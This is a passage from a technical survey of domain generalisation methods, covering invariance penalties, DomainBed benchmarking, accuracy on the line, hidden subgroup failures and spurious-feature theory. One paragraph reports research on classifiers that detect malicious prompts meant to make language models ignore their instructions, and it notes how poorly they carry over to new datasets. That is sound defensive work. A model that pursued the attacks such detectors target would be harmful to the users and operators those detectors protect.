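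$$\min_{\varphi}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w\circ\varphi)\big]+\max_{\Psi}\ \lambda(\Psi,\varphi)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w|\nabla_wR(w\circ\varphi)|\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Here the different environments correspond to different values of the classifier $w$, and the average $\mathbb{E}_w$ runs over them.

This removes a setting the developer would otherwise have to tune, but it does not determine a sensible balance. The squared term is never negative, so whenever it is positive, the inner maximisation makes $\lambda$ as large as its parameters allow. The balance between fit and invariance then depends on the limits placed on $\Psi$ and on when training stops. If the developer instead specified an acceptable level for the penalty, $\lambda$ could stop rising once the penalty fell to that level.

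Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ for some $p>1$. But these lengths have a finite sum, so the parameters would converge whatever direction each step took. With $p=2$, for example, neither the network's parameters nor $\Psi$ can move more than about 1.64 from where they started. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the algorithm reaches a solution. In experiments, the method beat the version without a learned weight in most cases.

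### Reweighting the environments

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, use the idea of a Pareto front to balance the environments against one another. At each round, their method trains a separate copy of the network on each environment $i$ for a few steps and records the resulting update $h_i$. The shared network then moves by

$$h=\bar h+\kappa\,\|\bar h\|\,\frac{h_\pi}{\|h_\pi\|},\qquad h_\pi=\sum_i\pi_ih_i,$$

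where $\bar h$ is the average of the updates and the weights $\pi_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The method chooses them, roughly speaking, to emphasise the environments whose updates agree least with the average. The parameter $\kappa$ limits how far the result can be from the ERM update, and $\kappa=0$ gives ERM. The method avoids second derivatives, which make some other ways of matching gradients expensive.

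Reweighting environments cannot replace an invariance objective in the two-bit counterexample. At the invariant predictor, relying slightly more on colour lowers the loss in both training environments. If each copy $h_i$ takes a single small step, it moves towards colour, and so does any combination of the copies with non-negative weights. The shared network therefore cannot settle on the invariant predictor. Taking several steps per environment complicates this argument, but the method still has no term that penalises an unstable feature if it lowers the loss in every training environment.

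The results are reasonably consistent with this analysis. The method averaged 71.7% accuracy across DomainBed's seven datasets, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. It beat ERM on all five photographic datasets, with the largest gain, 4.4 points, on VLCS. On Colored MNIST it reached 66.3%, above ERM's 57.8% but below V-REx's 67.0% and Fishr's 68.8%.

These comparisons used validation data from the test environment. Do and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the shared network, selecting models with validation data from either the test environment or the training environments. At the best rate, average accuracy was 70.5% with data from the test environment and 66.9% with data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 51.4%. Raising the parameter $\kappa$ from 0.05 to 0.5 increased average accuracy from 67.2% to 70.7% when selection used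 the test environment. So although the method learns the weights of the environments, the developer still has to choose how far to depart from ERM.

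## The case for ordinary training, and whether the benchmarks can test it

Some researchers doubt that any of these methods is worth using. They argue that a large network trained with ERM on varied data, with careful tuning, already learns most of what carries over to new environments. An invariance penalty needs environment labels, which ERM does not, and adds a setting that is hard to choose. The best-known evidence for this view is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper. It introduced the DomainBed suite and found that no specialised method beat ERM by more than one point on average. Defenders of invariance reply that benchmarks like DomainBed contain few shifts in which relying on spurious features hurts performance.

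### How DomainBed compared the methods

Before DomainBed, papers differed in their networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings, so any of these differences could explain a published gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time. They tried 20 random settings for each method and held-out environment, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

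They also compared three ways of selecting a model:

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them. This assumes that all the environments come from one common distribution.
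- Oracle selection uses validation data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to one query per setting, with no choice of when to stop training.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, then accuracy on Colored MNIST alone. MMD, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features across environments.

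| Selection | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Changing the selection rule moved ERM's average by up to 5.1 points, far more than any method gained over ERM under the same rule. ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that the same techniques might improve other methods too. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

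IRM's one clear success came on Colored MNIST with oracle selection, where it beat ERM by 11.7 points. On the other six datasets it was 1.8 points worse on average, even with oracle selection. When models were selected without test data, its advantage on Colored MNIST almost disappeared. Leave-one-domain-out selection is especially unsuited to this task because there are only three environments. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each candidate trains on a single environment, so there is no other training environment to compare it with when computing an invariance penalty.

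### Accuracy on the line

A second argument for ERM comes from comparing many models on the same shift. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also have higher accuracy in new environments, and that the relation is nearly linear, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This stretches the scale near 100%, so an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as much as one from 90% to 95.7%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define the property as

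$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every model } f,$$

where ID stands for in-distribution, $a$ sets the slope and $\epsilon$ the permitted scatter.

If spurious features did much harm in practice, the models that rely on them most should have high accuracy in training environments and low accuracy elsewhere. The upward line suggests that such models are rare. It also suggests a simple strategy of improving in-distribution accuracy and expecting OOD accuracy to follow.

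### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison beyond ordinary image classification. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on action recognition, machine fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis, and selected models by training-domain validation.

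They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their results favour those methods more than this suggests. When the networks were trained on several environments, three methods had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons across datasets and input types. One of them, MOOSA, gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points over ERM, with the largest gain on fault diagnosis (78.2% compared with 69.9%). Another, JAT, which trains features so that an input's environment is hard to identify from them, gained between 0.5 and 4.1 points.

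The sceptical conclusion holds better for the field as a whole, because rankings changed so much between tasks. MBCD was the best or close to the best method for three of the four input combinations on one of the action datasets, but came last on fault diagnosis, below ERM. None of the methods uses an IRM-type penalty, so the study provides little evidence for or against IRM.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. Fomin trained the classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they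 came from a dataset held out of training. This gap of 8.4 points was near the low end of the range across the four models, which was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies.

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Removing features that depended on particular datasets | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training to hide the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 |
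| Weighting datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balancing types of attack | −0.8 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None came close to closing the gap, although the comparison is rough because the gap is measured in AUC and the changes appear to be in accuracy. The gain of 0.7 also came from a different model, Gemma-3-27B. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive.

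This problem is hard because some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help detect attacks. The last remedy, removing the 16 directions, raised accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

These results are evidence against the remedies, but they hardly show that ERM is good enough, since ERM produced the gap. They also do not test IRM, which would have its own difficulty with these datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a representation that identifies one of them also reveals the label. IRM's constraint does not exclude such a representation, because the constraint ignores representation values that occur in only one environment.

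### When a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM does well on standard benchmarks because most of them lack harmful shifts. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well in the test environment. In a well-specified benchmark, a predictor restricted to stable features does better in the test environment than one that uses all features.

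*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a medical example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube can score well if the test images also contain tubes, but then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

A model with two features shows how large the shift must be. Let the label $Y$ be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the stable feature $X_1$ is Gaussian with mean $Y$ and variance 1 everywhere. The spurious feature $X_2$ has the same distribution in training, but in the test environment it has mean $mY$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The two are independent given the label. A classifier that predicts the sign of $X_1+vX_2$ then has test accuracy

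$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+vm}{\sqrt{1+v^2\tau^2}}\right).$$

In training, the best classifier sets $v=1$ and is right 92.1% of the time, while one that ignores $X_2$ is right 84.1%. The table shows how the ranking changes in the test environment when $\tau=1$.

| Mean of the spurious feature, $m$ | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using only the stable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% |
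| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The stable classifier, which ignores the spurious correlation, does better once that correlation loses more than half its strength, even if it does not reverse. A noisier feature has a similar effect, and if $m$ stays at 1, the stable classifier does better once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.73. This agrees with the condition in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that the spurious correlation must either reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

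The same model explains the link with accuracy on the line. Raising $v$ from 0 to 1 always increases training accuracy. If $m$ is zero or negative, raising $v$ also steadily lowers test accuracy, so the two accuracies are negatively correlated across classifiers with different values of $v$. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore treat a strong positive correlation as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified.

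But this sign is reliable only if the models differ in how much they use the spurious feature. Suppose they all set $v=1$ and differ only in how clearly they detect the stable feature, whose mean becomes $cY$. When the spurious feature fully reverses, probit accuracy is $(c+1)/\sqrt2$ in training and $(c-1)/\sqrt2$ in the test environment. These differ by a constant, so the correlation across models is perfect even though the shift is severe. The formal definition above would exclude this case because it allows no intercept, so the line must pass through 50% accuracy in both environments, but the correlation coefficient researchers measure in practice allows any intercept.

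### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. According to Stanford HAI, they also found harmful spurious correlations in CivilComments, so the problem affects text as well as images. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change the data.

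Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. They also asked whether these were the right datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

Even Colored MNIST tests reliance on colour in only one of its three splits. If a developer holds out the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, it agrees in only 45% of the pooled data from the other two, so colour barely helps ERM predict the training labels. Relying on colour helps in training and hurts at test time only when the developer holds out the environment where the correlation is reversed. That split contributes one twenty-first of DomainBed's overall average, so a gain of 60 points there would raise the average by less than three points.

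*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the choice of environments matters. Standard methods did well in two environments but badly in the third, where the relationship between colour and label was reversed. Adding an environment where colour matched the label 70% of the time left a large difference in performance between the worst and the median environment. Adding one where the relationship was also reversed, though less strongly, made that difference much smaller.

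A sceptic can answer that the positive correlations reflect the shifts that occur in practice. If most naturally collected shifts do little harm to ERM, harmful shifts may be uncommon, and choosing benchmarks where ERM does badly would exaggerate their importance. A well-specified benchmark measures what happens when a harmful shift occurs, but not how often one occurs. This argument is weaker in medicine, where a rare failure can do serious harm, and it assumes that the benchmarks represent real use.

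### Searching for hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for harmful shifts inside the existing benchmarks. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy could do better on a whole test set but worse on a group of examples within it. OODSelect searches for such a group without subgroup labels.

They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training environments, varying the architecture, the pretraining and other settings. For each model they record its in-distribution accuracy and which test examples it classifies correctly. They then give every one of the $d$ test examples a selection weight between 0 and 1 and minimise

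$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of example $j$, $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the accuracy on the selected examples and $S$ is the desired size of the subset. They choose the subset with one group of models and measure the correlation on others. The table gives the largest subset they found for each test set with a correlation below $-0.3$. Shares follow from the counts.

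| Test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

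On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and $-0.60$ for the subset. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 for the full test set and $-0.77$ for a subset of 1,000 photographs. That subset contains more infrared images and partly hidden animals, while the excluded photographs tend to resemble the training photographs, with the animal in daylight at the centre of the frame.

Two controls make a trivial explanation less likely. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result. Healthy patients also made up 39% of the X-ray subset and 38% of the full set, so the search did not simply pick one class.

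### What a selected subset can prove

The correlation holds for models that were not used in the selection, so it is not an accident of particular networks. It is less certain to hold for new patients, because OODSelect chooses individual examples by how models perform on them and gives no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to the group. A stronger test would be to describe the group in medical terms, then check the correlation on new X-rays that fit the description.

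A large subset can have a negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy even if only a minority of its examples are strongly negatively correlated with it and the rest are uncorrelated. This is because accuracy, before the probit transform, is an average over examples, so its covariance with in-distribution accuracy is the average of the examples' covariances. The X-ray result therefore means that 23% of patients account for all of the positive correlation, not that better models do worse on each of the other 77%.

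Wrong labels could produce some of these negative examples. If a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong, while a weak model will sometimes match the label by chance. This is the pattern OODSelect selects for. The control using the most misclassified examples shows that they do not produce the pattern as a group, but it does not show that the selected subset is correctly labelled.

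Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist, and on PACS they found only a small one. They wrote in the preprint that the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling, but softened this to "can be" in the abstract of the conference version.

The positive correlation still holds for the full test set, so a developer who cares about average accuracy over those patients should still prefer the models with higher in-distribution accuracy. Someone responsible for patients in the subset might choose differently.

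### Inverse correlations on whole datasets

Some studies find inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance without selecting test examples. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues challenge an earlier large-scale comparison that "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They tested a more varied set of models and found inverse correlations on some real datasets.

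They attribute the difference to how researchers choose models. If every model comes from ordinary training, all of them may rely on the same features and differ mainly in quality, which produces an upward line. Selecting by in-distribution accuracy then removes the models that could have shown a trade-off. In the Gaussian example with $m=0$, this rule always selects the classifier that uses both features, which loses 8 points of test accuracy. A researcher who keeps only the selected models would not see the loss.

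This criticism applies to DomainBed's training-domain validation. On Colored MNIST, all nine methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% under that rule, while IRM reached 70.2% with oracle selection. The search had produced better models, but others had higher validation accuracy and were selected.

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2025) identifies another cause, the combination of noisy labels and nuisance features that carry no information about the label. A network that fits wrong labels needs some way to tell those examples apart, and it can use the nuisance features to do so. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 1,000 such features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.6. But if every feature shifts by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, the score changes by 2, enough to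 move a typical positive case from $+1$ to $-1$. Sanyal and colleagues find that under these conditions ID and OOD accuracy can become negatively correlated, and that more data may not help.

Such an inverse correlation is weak support for invariance penalties. A network that has memorised its training data can have a penalty close to zero, so improving the labels or reducing memorisation would be a more direct remedy. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that several domain generalisation methods are more robust to label noise in theory, but its experiments give no clear evidence that this robustness improves performance in general.

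### What would settle the dispute

The critics have shown that standard benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on spurious features, but not that invariance methods would outperform ERM on better ones. ERM can fail on a harmful shift while every alternative fails too, as happens on DomainBed's reversed Colored MNIST when researchers select models without test data.

A method can also beat ERM on a well-specified benchmark for reasons that have nothing to do with invariance. On CivilComments, a dataset with harmful correlations, Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1's worst-group accuracy was about 10 points higher than ERM's. That gain could come from invariance, but Wald and colleagues raised an ERM model's accuracy by 13 points just by recalibrating its outputs on pooled data, with no invariance requirement.

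A decisive test would start with natural data from many environments and a spurious feature that people can identify, such as chest tubes marked on every X-ray where they appear. Researchers would train a reference model on data in which the tube carries no information about the diagnosis. If this model did not beat ERM in the test hospitals, the shift would be too mild to test anything. If it did, the difference would measure the possible gain over ERM.

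The test would also need several held-out hospitals, with shifts from mild to severe, to measure the harm from unnecessary invariance as well as the benefit of invariance. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) likewise recommends several test domains. It also proposes replacing supervised pretraining with self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch, because a network pretrained on labelled images may already have been trained on images like those in the supposedly new domain.

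Each method would need a selection rule fixed in advance and could use no data from the test hospitals. ERM would get the same network, data augmentation and number of trials as the other methods, and the comparison would include recalibrated and reweighted versions of ERM. Recording where each method goes wrong would also help. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components for this purpose, because established evaluation methods do not show how much each factor contributes to poor performance.

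If invariance methods closed much of the gap between ERM and the reference model, and the adjusted versions of ERM did not, the sceptics would be wrong about shifts of this kind. If the reference model clearly outperformed ERM but the invariance methods did no better than ERM, defenders of those methods could no longer blame the benchmark.

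## Whether invariance must cost accuracy on the training distribution

Invariance can lower accuracy on the training distribution for two reasons. First, an unstable feature may carry information about the label that the stable features lack, so a model that ignores it predicts less accurately in the training environments, however much data it has. Second, a large network can fit a finite training set perfectly, and in some problems it has to give up this fit to become invariant. Both effects raise the training loss, but a worse fit to the training examples does not always mean lower accuracy on new data from the same environments.

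### The price of ignoring colour

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows the cost that remains with unlimited data. The digit bit is wrong 25% of the time, and the colour bit is wrong 10% or 20% of the time in the two training environments. Take the ERM predictor and the invariant predictor $0.5\,X_1$, both of which Kamath and colleagues give explicitly, and move a fraction $t$ of the way from one to the other:

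$$f_t=(1-t)\,f_{\mathrm{ERM}}+t\cdot 0.5\,X_1.$$

The average training loss and the loss in the reversed environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, are then

$$L_{\mathrm{train}}=0.218+0.157\,t^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{rev}}=0.985-0.861\,t+0.251\,t^2.$$

ERM already minimises the training loss, so the loss has no linear term in $t$ and a small step away from ERM barely increases it. The same step immediately reduces the reversed loss.

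| $t$ | Training loss | Reversed loss | Training accuracy | Reversed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.218 | 0.985 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.228 | 0.785 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.617 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.306 | 0.480 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 (invariant) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% | 75% |

Halfway along the path, training loss has risen by a quarter of its full increase, and reversed loss has fallen by about 60% of its full reduction. The first tenth of the path raises training loss by 0.002 and lowers reversed loss by 0.084, while the last tenth raises training loss by 0.030 and lowers reversed loss by only 0.038. If the loss is what matters, the final steps towards exact invariance in this example bring little improvement for the training loss they add.

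Accuracy changes in a single step, unlike the training loss. When the two bits disagree, the predictor follows colour until $t$ reaches 0.38 and follows the digit after that. At this point training accuracy drops by ten points and reversed accuracy rises by 65 points, while the training loss has risen by only 15% of its full increase.

This path need not be the Pareto front. For these two losses, each predictor on the front is the best one for some mixture of training and reversed data, and so for a single colour error rate between 0.15 and 0.9. The invariant predictor is the best one for a rate of 0.5, so both ends of the path are on the front. The midpoint is not on the front, because the best predictor for a rate of 0.305 has a slightly lower training loss and a reversed loss of 0.613 instead of 0.617. The difference is tiny here, but it could be larger in other problems.

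### When ignoring unstable features costs nothing

With unlimited data and the square loss used above, the best predictor built on a representation $\varphi$ has a higher training loss than ERM by exactly

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\varphi(X)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The loss in accuracy from invariance is zero only if the mean label given the full input equals the mean label given the representation. Invariance therefore does not reduce accuracy on the training distribution when the stable features contain all the input's information about the label.

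The gap between ERM and the invariant predictor in fit to the training distribution also shrinks quickly as the stable features improve. If the colour error rate averages 0.15, as above, the gap is 0.157 when the digit is wrong 25% of the time, 0.046 at 10% and 0.0007 at 1%. The gap in accuracy disappears sooner, because the two predictors choose the same labels once the digit is more reliable than colour.

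Even when invariance doesn't reduce training accuracy, ordinary training may not produce an invariant model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives an example in which invariance would raise training accuracy. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends only on whether the first two bits differ. The third bit agrees with the label with probability $1-\lambda$. A model that uses the first two bits is always right, while one that uses only the third is wrong with probability $\lambda$.

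LaBonte and Muthukumar train a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent. They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, the trained network classifies nearly all inputs correctly when the third bit agrees with the label and nearly all incorrectly when it doesn't. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third bit were uninformative. The network learns the third bit first because it can use that bit directly, whereas the true rule requires combining two bits. Once it classifies most examples confidently, the remaining errors produce too weak a signal for it to learn the true rule.

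Every training step uses fresh data, so memorisation plays no part. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare. For a constant $\lambda$, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, but does not forget the third bit. A model's reliance on a spurious feature is thus weak evidence that the feature makes it more accurate.

### Representations that hide the environment

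Some methods try to make the representation independent of the environment, which can reduce accuracy even when the stable features determine the label. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, calculate how independent the representation can be while keeping full accuracy. Let the entropy $H(e)$ measure the uncertainty about which environment an example came from, and $H(e\mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains given its representation $h$. Complete independence means that the two are equal.

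Suppose that the labels contain no noise and the representation determines the label, so that $H(Y\mid h)=0$. Then

$$H(e\mid h)\ \le\ H(e,Y\mid h)\ =\ H(Y\mid h)+H(e\mid h,Y)\ \le\ H(e\mid Y).$$

The representation determines the label, and the label gives information about the environment, so the entropy of the environment given the representation is at most $H(e\mid Y)$. A representation that outputs only the label reaches this maximum, which Akuzawa and colleagues call accuracy-constrained domain invariance.

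For example, take two equally common environments in which 90% and 10% of the labels are positive. A positive label then implies a 90% chance of the first environment, so $H(e\mid Y)$ is 0.469 bits, while $H(e)$ is 1 bit. A fully accurate representation must therefore contain at least 0.531 bits of information about the environment. A representation that contained no information about the environment would allow at most 60% accuracy.

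If the labels are noisy, the bound rises by $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label given the full input. A conflict is then certain only when the environment and the label share more information than $H(Y\mid X)$.

This loss of accuracy does not apply to IRM or to matching representations separately within each label, because a representation that outputs the true label meets the invariance requirements of both methods.

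Akuzawa and colleagues turn the bound into a training method called AFLAC. As in earlier adversarial methods, a second network predicts the environment from the representation. AFLAC trains the featuriser so that this prediction matches the frequency of each environment among examples with the same label, whereas earlier methods trained it to make the prediction fail. In the example above, the target for a positive case would be 90% and 10% rather than 50% and 50%.

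The table compares AFLAC with ERM and with a version of AFLAC that aims for complete independence. It gives average accuracy in new environments on rotated digits, PACS, wearable-sensor movement data (WISDM) and emotional speech (IEMOCAP).

| Dataset | ERM | Complete independence | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, first version | 92.3% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
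| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

AFLAC beat the version that aims for complete independence by a small but consistent 0.7 to 0.9 points across the datasets. But with a well-chosen penalty weight, methods that aim for complete independence sometimes beat AFLAC. Akuzawa and colleagues suggest that giving up some accuracy in the training environments occasionally improves accuracy in a new one. The right weight is difficult to find without data from the new environment. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy in the new environment peaked at a moderate weight and collapsed at higher weights.

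### How limited data make a spurious feature useful

When data are limited, a spurious feature can improve predictions even if it adds no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study a linear regression in which the label depends only on core features and noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones.

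If there are more examples than features, least squares puts no weight on spurious features on average, but its estimates are noisy. Ridge regression reduces the noise by penalising large coefficients, which usually lowers the error on new data from the same distribution. It also shifts some weight from core features to spurious ones. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and their true coefficients are 1 and 0. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the coefficients become 0.81 and 0.14.

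Bombari and Mondelli prove that the regularisation penalty that minimises in-distribution error lies in a range where the model relies on spurious features and this reliance increases with the penalty. The proof assumes that the core features are uncorrelated with one another and that there are enough examples per feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the training environments will therefore select a model that relies somewhat on spurious features. Removing this reliance lowers accuracy, but by less as the sample grows, because a larger sample needs less regularisation.

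Large models can behave as though they were trained with such a penalty even when they weren't. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a fixed, random hidden layer that has far more units than there are training examples. Its predictions closely match those of ridge regression with a positive penalty proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of examples. They also find that a fully trained network with one hidden layer relied on spurious features without any explicit penalty, on a version of Colored MNIST and on photographs of boats and trucks.

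### Why a perfect fit can rule out invariance

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that fitting the training data perfectly can make invariance impossible to learn. The result concerns interpolating classifiers, which separate all their training data without error. Such classifiers often do well on new data from the same distribution, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting.

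In their model, the label $Y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

$$X=Y(\mu_c+\theta\mu_s)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\sigma^2\text{ in each dimension}.$$

The stable signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to it, and its strength and sign depend on the environment's parameter $\theta$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. The training data contain $N_1$ examples from an environment with $\theta_1=1$ and $N_2$ from one with a different value, $\theta_2$. The number of dimensions is much larger than the total number of examples, $N$.

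A linear classifier $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot X$. Its error rate in environment $\theta$ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. Its robust error is the highest error rate over all values of $\theta$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, the robust error is at least 50%, because the spurious signal outweighs or cancels the stable one at $\theta=-1$.

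The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with a margin, meaning that every training example is on the correct side of the boundary and more than $\gamma\sigma\sqrt d$ away from it. The number $\gamma$ can be as small as one likes, provided it is positive. For more than 65 examples per environment and a suitable $\theta_2$, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with at least 99% probability:

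- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below any chosen level $\epsilon$.
- Averaging the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the training data with a margin.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

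A classifier can, in principle, be invariant and fit the training data perfectly. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the ideal classifier $w=\mu_c$ separates the training data. But many other classifiers also separate it, and no algorithm can reliably tell from the data which is invariant.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a direction chosen without knowledge of $\mu_c$ is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to it. Any part of $w$ that does not come from the training examples therefore has almost no effect on its accuracy, so we can treat $w$ as a weighted sum of the examples, $\sum_i\beta_iY_iX_i$. The examples are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so the margin on example $i$ depends mainly on its own weight, $\beta_i$. This weight must be positive for $w$ to classify the example correctly by a margin. Every example from the environment with $\theta_1=1$ then adds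 some of the spurious signal to $w$, and the other environment can cancel it only if $\theta_2$ is sufficiently negative.

Suppose there are 800 examples with $\theta=1$ and 100 with $\theta=0$, all weighted equally, and that $\mu_c$ has length 1 and $\mu_s$ has length 2. Apart from noise, $w\cdot\mu_s$ is then proportional to $800\times4=3{,}200$ and $w\cdot\mu_c$ to 900, so the classifier does worse than guessing in any environment where $\theta$ is below about $-0.28$.

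### How a two-stage method avoids the failure

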